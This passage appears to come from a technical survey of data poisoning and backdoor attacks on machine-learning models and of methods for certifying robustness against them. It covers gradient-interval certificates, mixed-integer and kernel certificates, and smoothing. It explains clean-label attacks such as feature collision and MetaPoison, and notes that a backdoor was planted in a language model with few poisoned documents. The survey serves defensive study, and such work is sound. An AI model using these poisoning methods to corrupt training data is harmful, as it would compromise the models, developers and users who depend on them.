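Earlier proofs assumed an attacker who could poison more examples or knew more about the training data. Peinemann and colleagues recount that Hoang showed in 2024 how one example can make any chosen linear or logistic regression model optimal by cancelling the summed gradient of all the other examples. Hoang's attack requires knowing the whole training set.

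According to Peinemann and colleagues' summary, Manoj and Blum showed in 2021 that a backdoor can be planted with on the order of (d + 1 + ln(1/p))/e poisoned examples when the clean data occupy only part of the input space. Here d is the input dimension, e is the permitted error on triggered inputs, and p is the failure probability. The number of poisoned examples doesn't depend on the training set size n, but it can be large. For d = 784 and e = p = 1%, it is about 79,000, ignoring constants, which is more than MNIST's training set.

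*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* covers networks of any fixed size and any training algorithm. Its attacker adds the trigger to a share a of the training examples in the target class and keeps their labels. The clean error is then at most (4 − 2a)/(1 − a) times the training error, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. For a = 1% the factor is about 4. The bound on triggered inputs needs three further conditions:

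- The trigger makes a network trained on clean data misclassify images of the target class.
- It looks similar on images of all classes.
- The poisoned and clean networks' outputs for the target label differ by nearly the same amount when they see the trigger alone as when they see it on an image.

The share of triggered inputs that the model does not assign to the target label is then at most of order 1/a times the average training loss, plus error terms. If the attacker poisons one of 6,000 images in the target class, 1/a is 6,000, so the bound is useful only if the average training loss is far below 0.0002. A bound that holds for every training algorithm can hardly avoid such a factor, because a network can fail to fit a single example and still have a very low average loss. Peinemann and colleagues avoid it by assuming that training reaches the minimum and by making the poisoned example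 long enough to outweigh the others.

None of these theorems cover language models, but Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor in one.

### The role of regularisation

A stronger penalty makes a linear backdoor harder to plant, but in a random direction the effect is small until the penalty is very strong. For n = 1,000 and τ = 0.17, strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.0001 raises the required length only from 170 to 216, but at C = 0.000001 it is about 1,090. In an unused direction, the penalty is the only obstacle, and the required length is 1/√C.

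Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a formula that combines the penalty with the poisoning fraction. The model is ridge regression on the features of a kernel k, with penalty λ. The attacker adds m nearly identical examples at a point z, all with the wrong label y′. Their effect on the output at a triggered input x₀ is

k(x₀, z) · y′ · m/(nλ + k(z, z) m).

If both kernel values are 1, the effect is y′ times ε/(λ + ε), where ε = m/n. With λ = 0.01, poisoning 1% of the data produces half of the largest possible effect, and poisoning 0.1% produces 9%. A single example among 60,000 produces half only if λ is as small as 0.000017.

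The formula assumes that the clean data hardly interact with the poison at the trigger. In a linear model, this assumption is exact if the poison lies in a direction that the clean data do not use. A single example of length r, used as its own trigger, then achieves r²/(nλ + r²) of the full effect. If the poison lies in a random direction, most of the length that Peinemann and colleagues require is needed to overcome the interference that Granziol neglects.

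Granziol and Flynn's earlier paper, *A linear approach to data poisoning* (2025), derives the mean and variance of the prediction as functions of the poisoning fraction and the penalty, according to Granziol's summary. It assumes random data with random labels, so it can't show how much a given penalty would reduce clean accuracy.

The drawback is that a penalty strong enough to suppress 100 poisoned examples also suppresses 100 unusual legitimate ones, because the same formula applies to both. Suppose that 100 of 60,000 images form a rare but correctly labelled group that has little in common with the rest. The model's output on them reaches 63% of the correct value with λ = 0.001, but only 14% with λ = 0.01.

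Granziol proposes penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and proves that this reduces a kernel model's capacity to fit its training data. For a linear model, this penalty is equivalent to a larger λ, so it offers no new protection. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger gradient penalty made the backdoor less successful but always lowered test accuracy.

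## Computing a certificate for one training run

The bounds for SGD and for wide networks use constants that must cover every dataset and every run. Someone who has a training set can instead compute a certificate for one run, which can be useful even when the general bounds are too loose to be.

### An interval for every weight

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method called Abstract Gradient Training. It runs ordinary gradient descent and also keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, chosen so that no permitted attack can push the weight outside them. Before training, both limits equal the initial weight. Each step then has four parts:

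1. Find the smallest and largest value that each coordinate of each example's gradient can take for any weights within the current limits. This accounts for poison in earlier steps.
2. Do the same again, but also let the example's input and label change as far as the attacker may change them. The difference between the two upper bounds is the most that poisoning this example can add now.
3. For each weight, add up the upper bounds from part 1, add the k largest differences from part 2, and divide by the batch size. This gives an upper bound on the average gradient, and the lower bound works the same way.
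4. Subtract η times the upper bound from the weight's lower limit, and η times the lower bound from its upper limit.

After the last step, the method computes the range of each class's score on a test input for all weights within the final limits. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and passes this check.

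In a ReLU network, the method passes intervals forward through the layers to bound the scores and then backward to bound the gradients. If a hidden unit's weighted sum could have either sign, its derivative could be 0 or 1, so the method uses the interval from 0 to 1. The jumps in ReLU gradients that ruled out a bound proportional to ‖δ‖ therefore only widen the intervals. Interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic. Sosnin and colleagues also adapt CROWN, an algorithm that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Its bounds tend to be tighter for deep networks, but plain intervals can be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound.

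### How the intervals widen

Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts w · x, and its ten training examples all have input 1 and label +1. Training starts at w = 0 and uses gradient descent on the squared loss ½(w − y)², with step size 0.5 and all ten examples in every step. The attacker may flip one label.

In the first step, a clean example has gradient −1 and a flipped one has gradient +1. The average gradient therefore lies between −1 and −0.8, and the new weight between 0.4 and 0.5.

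In the second step, a clean example's gradient is w − 1, which lies between −0.6 and −0.5. A flip adds 2 to one gradient and 0.2 to the average, so the average lies between −0.6 and −0.3. The new lower limit is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and the new upper limit is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The following steps work in the same way:

| Step | Computed interval | Actual weight after one flip | Actual weight on clean data |
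|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.44 to 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.21 to 1.53 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.15 to 1.93 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The interval still guarantees a positive score for a test input of 1 after five steps but no longer does after six, even though no flip brings the weight close to zero.

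The interval is too wide because the method combines the lowest possible weight with the largest possible gradient, which only the highest possible weight could produce. In real training, a weight that is too high gets a gradient that pulls it back, so the clean and poisoned weights never differ by more than 0.2. But the computed interval grows exponentially, reaching a width of 0.2 × (1.5^t − 1) after t steps. With 1,000 examples and one flip, the interval takes only about 11 more steps to become as wide as it is here after six.

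Sosnin and colleagues found that useful certificates often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Their MNIST run puts all 60,000 images into every batch and makes three passes, so it takes only three gradient steps.

The method also widens the intervals by selecting the k worst examples separately for each weight. Suppose poisoning example A can add 3 to the first weight's gradient and 1 to the second's, while poisoning example B can add 1 and 3. An attacker who may change only one example can add (3, 1) or (1, 3), but the method allows for (3, 3).

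The method also allows for k poisoned examples in every batch. With ten batches and k = 50, it allows for 500 changed gradients per pass, but the guarantee covers only 50 poisoned examples in the whole dataset, because all of them could fall into one batch. If the attacker doesn't know the data order and the poisoned examples are spread at random, a weaker, probabilistic guarantee covers more. For example, if 300 of 60,000 examples are poisoned, the probability that any of the ten batches contains more than 50 of them is below 1%.

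An attacker who can replace whole examples can introduce arbitrarily large gradients. Training must therefore clip every coordinate of every gradient to between −κ and κ, a change to the training algorithm that the certificates for perturbed inputs and flipped labels do not require. For the upper bound, the method replaces the k smallest clean gradients with κ.

### Certified accuracy on images

The most detailed test of input poisoning uses OCT-MNIST, a dataset of retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues trained a convolutional network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out scans that show drusen, the rarest of the three abnormal classes. They then fine-tuned the fully connected part of the network on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them drusen scans that an attacker might have poisoned.

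- **Perturbed inputs:** the certified accuracy falls to the accuracy of the original network when the attacker can change about 500 scans per batch by up to 0.02 in every pixel.
- **Flipped labels:** it falls to the same level at about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. (An appendix says that new scans made up 30% of each batch, which would make this a third of them.)

Beyond these points, the certificate can't rule out that fine-tuning on poisoned data leaves the network worse than it was before fine-tuning. A change of 0.02 in every pixel has Euclidean length 0.056 after an image of length 10 is scaled to length 1, which is about three times what the wide-network theorems allow even at the largest margin.

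Robustness to backdoors is harder to certify. Even without any poisoning, a trigger that changes each pixel by 0.009 brings the certified accuracy on triggered inputs below 50%, because the network is sensitive to changes in its test inputs.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reuses these case studies, so the matching figures in the two papers are not independent evidence. It adds more detail on how long other methods take for label flips on MNIST. Deep Partition Aggregation, which works much like the voting learner of Blum and colleagues, took about 20 hours with 3,000 models, against a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training, but it certified a higher accuracy at every number of flips compared. Voting is therefore the better choice here for someone free to redesign training, while the interval method is useful for assessing an existing training procedure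 that can't be changed.

According to both papers, computing the intervals typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The timings in the 2024 paper range from 1.3 times the ordinary training time for a self-driving model to 9.6 times for OCT-MNIST.

### Following the whole run at once

The intervals would be tighter if the method accounted for how weights and gradients depend on each other. A mixed-integer program can do this. It is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, these are mostly 0 or 1 and represent decisions such as whether the attacker changes an example.

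Sosnin and colleagues (2025) compare several methods on 128 points in two crescent-shaped classes. They train a support vector machine with ten weights for 14 steps, and the attacker may flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals, with computing times in brackets.

| Method | Bounds computed one step at a time | Bounds computed for all 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
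| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2.2 s) | not applicable |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
| Mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints | 198.5 (290 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the width, while solving the whole run exactly removes over 95%. Most of the looseness therefore comes from not tracking, from one step to the next, which combinations of weights can occur together.

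With one flip there are 128 possible poisoned datasets, so Sosnin and colleagues also trained on each of them. For every limit computed for the whole run, they found a flip that reaches it. Retraining is simpler than solving the program when only one label is flipped, but there are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 labels.

### Encoding attack, training and test together

Even when the limit for each weight is exact, the resulting box contains combinations of weights that no attack can produce. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this last source of looseness by adding the test predictions to the program. The program has three groups of constraints:

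- **Attack:** a variable equal to 0 or 1 marks whether the attacker changes each example, and these variables add up to at most k. An example with a 0 keeps its input and label.
- **Training:** the score and gradient of every example and the weights at every step are variables. For the hinge loss, another 0-1 variable records which side of the corner each score is on. The weights and the poisoned inputs are both unknown, so their products make some constraints quadratic.
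- **Test:** a 0-1 variable records the predicted class of each test input. The solver looks for the attack that causes the most errors.

The solver divides the possible attacks into groups and discards a group once it proves that no attack in it does more damage than the best one found so far. Throughout the search, it keeps that best attack and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do. For example, if the best attack found causes 7 errors on 40 test inputs and the solver has proved that no attack causes more than 12, the worst-case accuracy is between 70% and 82.5%, and the certificate is 70%. If the solver runs until the two error counts are equal, the certificate equals the worst-case accuracy.

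Sosnin and colleagues speed up both sides of this search. To find strong attacks, they swap a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retrain quickly on a graphics processor and keep any improvement. For label flips, they can also prove that an attack is optimal by trying every combination, but only up to about four flips. To tighten the proved limit, they compute better bounds on the test scores in advance, over a region that contains all the test inputs. This takes two optimisation problems in total instead of two for every input.

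The experiments use three small datasets:

| Dataset | Training and test examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two flower species | 80 and 20 | 4 | 8 examples replaced |
| Diabetes, predicting disease progression | 320 and 89 | 10 | 50 target values changed by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons, two crescents | 100 and 40 | 2, expanded to 9 | a varying number of label flips |

Every experiment trains a linear model and gives the solver at most one hour on eight processor threads. On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality only for fewer than six flips. For six or more, the certificate remains valid but may be too pessimistic. On the diabetes data, where the goal was to keep the training loss high, the best attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

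Older incomplete methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified a test accuracy of 0% in every setting considered. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has a large effect on the average gradient. The exact method can't do worse than the older ones, even when it runs out of time, because it starts from the same interval bounds.

The formulation also covers ReLU networks, but it then needs a 0-1 variable for each hidden unit on each example at each step. The Iris run has 16 steps with 20 examples each, so a linear classifier needs 320 0-1 variables for the training loss. A hidden layer of 100 units would add 32,000.

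### Exact label certificates through a kernel

If only labels can change, a certificate can be computed without following the training steps. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that an infinitely wide network trained on a penalised hinge loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel. The kernel depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so flipping labels doesn't change it.

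For any set of labels, a known list of conditions describes the support vector machine's solution. Sabanayagam and colleagues write these conditions as linear constraints with 0-1 variables and use the solver to find the permitted flips that push a test score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its sign under those flips, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction. Since the constraints describe the end of training, the result doesn't depend on the order of the data or on one particular random initialisation.

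The program has three 0-1 variables for each labelled example. Solving it is NP-hard in general, as is finding the fewest flips that change one prediction. The experiments therefore use very few labels. In one of them, the network sorts scientific papers from the Cora-ML citation dataset into two subjects after training on ten labelled papers from each. The table shows the share of 50 test predictions that remain unchanged under the worst set of flips.

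| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Ordinary network | Graph convolutional network, which also uses citation links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 46.8% |

These figures assume that the attacker must choose one set of flips for all the test papers. Far fewer predictions are safe if the attacker can choose new flips for each paper. With four flips chosen separately for each paper, no graph network in the comparison had any safe predictions, even though any single set of four flips left more than 40% of predictions unchanged for the networks shown. This gap is similar to the one between the attackable rate and the error rate.

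The output of a real network of width m differs from that of the support vector machine by order ln(m)/√m, with high probability. Ignoring constants, this is 0.09 for 10,000 hidden units. Sabanayagam and colleagues call the certificate incomplete when the network isn't wide enough. It could also be wrong, because a prediction that stays positive by only 0.01 in the support vector machine might change sign in the real network. A certificate is reliable only if its worst-case score exceeds the approximation error.

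This problem does not arise for an ordinary linear support vector machine without an offset, so the same program gives an exact certificate if training reaches the minimum. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* uses a similar kernel approach for perturbed inputs, but its certificates are not exact.

### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one the user started with. In the label version, published by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020, the smoothed classifier returns the prediction that would occur most often if the model were trained many times, with every label flipped independently with probability q each time. A few flips by an attacker then have less effect, because the random flips partly mask them.

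A simple calculation shows how this gives a certificate. If the attacker flips r labels, any particular pattern of noisy labels becomes at most ((1 − q)/q)^r times as likely as before. Suppose that a share a of the noisy models disagrees with the majority. After the attack, the share is at most

a · ((1 − q)/q)^r,

and the majority can't change while this is below 1/2. For a = 1%, the formula certifies one flip with q = 0.1 and nine flips with q = 0.4. But noise at q = 0.4 makes the labels much less informative, so fewer predictions will have a 99% majority in the first place.

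Estimating a generally requires training many models. With least squares, however, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so one can bound its distribution under random flips without retraining. In the 2024 comparison on MNIST, Abstract Gradient Training certified a higher accuracy than randomised smoothing only when the number of flips was small.

### Removing noise from the images

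To defend against clean-label attacks that perturb inputs, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin proposed in 2024 to add noise to the training images and then denoise them with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Denoising is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the added noise.

The certificate follows from the noise. Suppose that each run adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image, cleans the images and trains a model. If at least 99% of such models agree on a test input, the majority prediction can't change as long as

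√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_n‖²) < 2.33σ,

where δ_i is the perturbation of image i. The cleaning step can't weaken this guarantee, because it uses only the noisy images, provided that the attacker hasn't poisoned the diffusion model's own training data.

If an attacker moves one unit-length MNIST image by 0.1, σ must be at least 0.043. The noise on each image then has length about 1.2, slightly more than the image itself, and a good diffusion model may still recover the digit. If the attacker moves 600 images by 0.1 each, the left-hand side is 2.45 and σ must be at least 1.05. The noise is about 29 times as long as the image, so almost none of the digit can be recovered.

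The certificate covers the majority vote of many models, each trained on images with fresh noise added. A single model trained on one cleaned dataset takes less compute and may still resist known attacks, but the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the user can change the training procedure and how many examples there are.

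| Method | Attack covered | Model covered | Does training change? | Cost | How tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | perturbed inputs, label flips, replaced examples | any model trained by gradient steps | only for replaced examples, which require clipping | 1.3 to 10 times ordinary training in the reported runs | loose, and looser with every step |
| Mixed-integer program for the whole run | the same | ReLU networks in principle, linear models in the experiments | no, but the loss must be hinge or squared | up to an hour for a few hundred examples or fewer | exact if the solver finishes |
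| Kernel certificate | label flips | support vector machines and infinitely wide networks | no, but training must reach the minimum | practical for tens of labels | exact for these models, approximate for real networks |
| Randomised smoothing | label flips | mainly linear models | yes | many training runs, or a direct calculation for least squares | not exact |
| Noise and diffusion cleaning | perturbed inputs | any | yes | many training runs and a diffusion model | not exact, and useful only for small total perturbations |
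| Voting over separate blocks | any change to k examples | any | yes | 3,000 models and 20 hours on MNIST | not exact, but the best of three methods compared for label flips on MNIST |

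## Clean-label attacks on a linear layer over learned features

In a common form of transfer learning, practitioners take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, freeze every layer except the last, and train a new linear last layer on their own data. The frozen layers, called the feature extractor, turn an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features. Training the last layer is ordinary linear classification with φ(x) in place of x, so the theory of linear models applies however deep the frozen part is. Clean-label attacks on deep networks had their first big successes in this setting.

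### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced an attack called feature collision. The attacker chooses a target t, which is a test image the model should misclassify, and a base image b from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The attacker then searches for an image p that minimises

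‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base image. If b is a dog and t is a fish, a human labeller correctly labels p as a dog, although its features are those of a fish. The attacker adds p to the training data and does not modify t.

A linear layer can hardly treat the two images differently. If its weight vector is w, then

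w · φ(t) ≥ w · φ(p) − ‖w‖ ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖.

If, after training, the poison is on the dog side and closer to the target than to the boundary, the target must be on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained its last layer on 900 dog images and 900 fish images, plus one poisoned image, and repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. The attack still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 of 255 levels. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

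Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two images, one of which may be the target itself. In Blum and colleagues' terms, the attackable rate was 100% on these test images, while the error rate stayed below 1%.

### Why one prediction changes and the average doesn't

InceptionV3 produces 2,048 features and there were only 1,801 training images, so the weights can change in many directions without changing the score of any clean training image. Let r be the length of the component of φ(p) orthogonal to all the clean training features, and let u be the unit vector in its direction. Moving the weights by 3/r along u raises the poison's score by 3. If the target is a distance a from the poison in feature space, the target's score rises by at least 3(1 − a/r). With r = 10 and a = 3, this is 2.1, enough to turn a score of −2 positive. The scores of other test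 images change in proportion to their features' components along u, and the small loss of accuracy suggests that few of these components are large.

The one-poison backdoor attack also uses a direction that the clean data do not constrain. It requires the attacker to add a trigger to the test input, whereas in the clean-label attack the target's own features already point in such a direction.

These attacks can succeed even when training examples outnumber features. When Shafahi and colleagues added cats as a third class, they had 2,701 training images and still 2,048 features, and all 100 attacks succeeded.

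The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. A strong penalty on the weights would prevent such a large change, though it might reduce accuracy. With features of length at most 1 and a penalty of 0.1‖w‖² on the logistic loss, one poisoned example among 1,801 moves the minimiser, and therefore any score, by at most 0.006. The attack could then succeed only on targets already almost on the boundary.

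### The budget in feature space

When the extractor is frozen, the perturbation in the linear bounds is the change in the features. If the extractor is K-Lipschitz, a pixel change δ moves the features by at most K‖δ‖, so the budgets B and S must both be multiplied by K. This works for ReLU networks because their outputs change continuously with the input. Jumps in their gradients matter only when training also adjusts the lower layers.

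Suppose an attacker changes an image of length 1 by a perturbation of length 0.03. This is about half of what a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows if typical pixel values are around half the maximum. With K = 100, the features can change by at most 100 × 0.03 = 3. For the logistic loss with D = 5 and R = 1, the factor αDR + L of Wang and colleagues is 2.25.

| | Linear layer on pixels | Linear layer on features, K = 100 |
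|---|---|---|
| Bound on the change in the layer's input | 0.03 | 3 |
| Bound on the change in the gradient | 0.0675 | 6.75 |
| Poison's term in Theorem 2.2, 25 of 2,500 images perturbed | 0.007 | 0.675 |

The figures in the last column are larger than any real attack could achieve. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, and a logistic gradient is never longer than its input, so the gradient can change by at most 2. This limit reduces the poison's term to 0.2, the same as for 25 examples replaced outright. Once K‖δ‖ exceeds about 0.89, knowing that the pixel changes are small no longer improves the bound. Unless the user can prove that K is small, a guarantee based on the number of poisoned examples is therefore more useful than one based on how far they moved.

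K also depends on how the features are scaled. Doubling every feature doubles K, but the layer then needs weights only half as large. The product DK stays the same, and it limits how fast the final score can change with the pixels.

### Measured Lipschitz constants

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares an upper and a lower bound on it. The upper bound multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The lower bound is the fastest rate of change found at actual data points. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the two bounds are about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

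The gap is smaller for small networks, as these examples from Khromov and Singh and from *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) show:

| Network | Upper bound | Largest value found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with two-dimensional inputs (Khromov and Singh) | 389.1 | 144.2 |
| Fully connected network (*Lipschitz Bound Analysis*) | 800.5 | 18.91 |
| Convolutional network (*Lipschitz Bound Analysis*) | 733.2 | 2.25 |

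For the first network, the training points alone gave a lower bound of 135.8, and a million points spread over the whole input range gave 144.2. Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound reflects a network's real behaviour much better than the upper bound does. But a guarantee needs an upper bound, because an attacker looks for the images whose features change fastest.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares pairs of ImageNet samples and reports a Lipschitz ratio of only 0.0073 for AlexNet, an early image network. Different photographs are far apart, so this ratio gives little information about tiny perturbations.

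These constants describe whole networks and depend on the scaling of inputs and outputs, so none of them can be used directly as K for another extractor. The value K = 100 above is only an illustration. A user can find a lower bound on K by running feature collision on their own extractor and dividing the distance the features moved by the length of the pixel change.

### Later tests with a frozen extractor

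Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that success depends heavily on the experimental setting. They first reproduced one of the original feature-collision experiments, in which 50 poisons attack a small network and all its layers continue training. The attack succeeded 92% of the time. Changing one condition at a time lowered this to:

- 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18, a more modern network;
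- 7% when no pixel could change by more than 8/255;
- 7% when the victim saw a mirror image of the target.

They then built a standard benchmark. In its transfer-learning setting, the victim trains a linear layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, using a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100. The attacker perturbs 25 of those images by at most 8/255 per pixel. For training from scratch, the attacker perturbs 500 of 50,000 images.

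| Attack | Frozen extractor known to the attacker | Frozen extractor unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives 16% instead of 22% for feature collision with a known extractor.

The convex polytope attack comes from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). It crafts the poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The target's score is then the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, so if a linear layer gives every poison a positive score, the target's score is positive too. Bullseye polytope moves the plain average of the poisons' features toward the target's features, which keeps the target away from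 the edge of the region the poisons enclose.

The poisoning fraction alone doesn't predict these results. In the original experimental settings, with 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26% as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. In the benchmark, raising the number of poisons from 25 to 250 (every training image in one class) increased feature collision's success rate from 22% to 93%.

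Attack success also varies widely between targets, which averages do not show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, rank test images by how consistently models trained on clean data classify them correctly. In the same transfer-learning setting, feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the least consistent images but only 1.2% of the most consistent ones. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively. The ranking was not reliable on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, perhaps because the networks had too few training images per class.

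Xu and colleagues also estimate how much poison a target requires. They take a clean model and move its weights along one gradient until it gives the target the wanted label. Call the new weights w′. For poisoned training to settle at w′, the poisoned gradients must cancel the clean ones. In a two-class logistic layer, a poisoned example with score z contributes z/(1 + e^z) to this cancellation along w′, and this is never more than 0.278. If g is the average clean gradient at w′, the attacker therefore needs at least

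(w′ · g)/0.278

poisoned examples for each clean one. If w′ · g = 0.001, this is 0.36%, or 9 images for every 2,500 clean ones.

This is a lower bound for reaching one particular set of weights. Other weights may also misclassify the target and be easier to reach, so the formula doesn't prove that a smaller attack must fail. Xu and colleagues use a version of it for whole networks to compare how hard it is to make a target receive one wrong label rather than another. This version usually ranks the labels correctly, but for dogs it gave the higher requirement to the label that was easier to induce.

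### Training every layer

The collision exists only for the extractor the attacker used. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small pre-trained network, a single poison failed. The lower layers changed until the poison's features returned to those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The last layer's decision boundary barely moved. The poison's pixels still resemble the base image, so the network can learn to ignore the small perturbation that caused the collision.

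To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of many different base images. With 50 such poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. With planes as targets, it succeeded on 53% of those chosen at random and 70% of those the network classified with the lowest confidence.

Blending at 30% is a large perturbation. If the two images have length 1 and are a distance 1 apart, the blend moves the base image by 0.3, ten times as far as in the example with K = 100. Such an image still counts as clean-label only if a labeller doesn't notice the copy.

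### Poisons that allow for the training process

As in a two-layer network, a training step on the poison p moves the score of the target t in proportion to ∇f(p) · ∇f(t), where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights being trained. This inner product defines the neural tangent kernel. If only the last layer is trained, ∇f is the feature vector, and a feature collision makes the product large. If every layer is trained, ∇f also includes derivatives with respect to the lower weights and changes as those weights change, so the attacker must find a poison that still has the right effect later in training.

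Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, do this by simulating the victim's training. They run two SGD steps on the poisoned data, measure the loss for giving the target the wanted label, and calculate how each poisoned pixel should change to lower it. They average over 24 networks at different stages of training and restart each from new random weights when it reaches its final stage, so the poisons don't depend on one starting point. Simulating only two steps keeps the computation manageable, and making 500 poisons took about six hours on a GPU.

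When the victim continued training a pre-trained network, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images succeeded every time, without any blending. When the victim trained from scratch, poisoning 1% of the images succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in this setting. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed unless the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. The attack also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose architecture and training settings were hidden. Poisoning 0.5% of the images there succeeded more than 15% of the time.

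In feature space, MetaPoison's images don't collide with the target and lie outside the target's class. They could therefore defeat defences such as the one in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), which check whether a training image's label agrees with those of its neighbours in feature space.

More recent tests confirm that training from scratch doesn't make a network safe. Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 using gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*. They targeted 100 images of planes and tried to have each one classified as each of the nine other classes, for 900 cases in total. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight training runs in 59% of cases, but in fewer than 40% of the runs in 17% of cases. In a separate test on ten images that clean models classified very consistently, poisoning 5% of the data instead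 of 1% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

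## Comparing the bounds with attacks on real datasets

The attacks compared here add examples to the training data with any labels the attacker chooses. They test the bounds more severely than clean-label additions would, because a clean-label attacker can add only correctly labelled examples.

The worst-case error rate lies between the rate produced by the most damaging known attack and the upper bound. If that attack produces an error rate of 4% and the bound is 20%, the gap is 16 percentage points. The two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same data, learner and attacker.

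### Four attacks with 3% poison

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four attacks on linear support vector machines and logistic regression in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* The attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the number of clean ones. The influence attack adjusts its examples by gradient steps to raise the loss. The min-max attack adds the examples with the highest loss under the current model. The KKT attack and the model-targeted attack start from a bad model chosen by the attacker and search for examples that make training produce it.

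With a support vector machine, the best attack raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST 1–7 (telling the digits 1 and 7 apart) and by 2.7 on MNIST 6–9. The rise was 7.9 points on Dogfish, which consists of InceptionV3 features of dog and fish photographs, although the paper's text gives about 9. On the Enron spam dataset it was 31.9 points. Logistic regression gave similar results. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, so the large differences come from the data.

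### The general bound at the same budget

With the hinge loss, a gradient is never longer than the input, so replacing an example changes its gradient by at most 2R, where R is the largest input length. If an attacker replaces 3% of the examples, the poison's term in Theorem 2.2 of Wang and colleagues is

2D × 0.03 × 2R = 0.12DR.

The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so a bound on the loss also bounds the error rate. But once DR exceeds about 8, the poison's term alone is above 1, so the bound is uninformative.

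In the MNIST experiments DR can be much larger than 8. Suya and colleagues add a penalty of 0.045‖w‖², which by itself guarantees only that the weights have length at most 4.7. If the images have length 10, DR can be 47, which makes the poison's term 5.7. The measured rise in error was 0.024.

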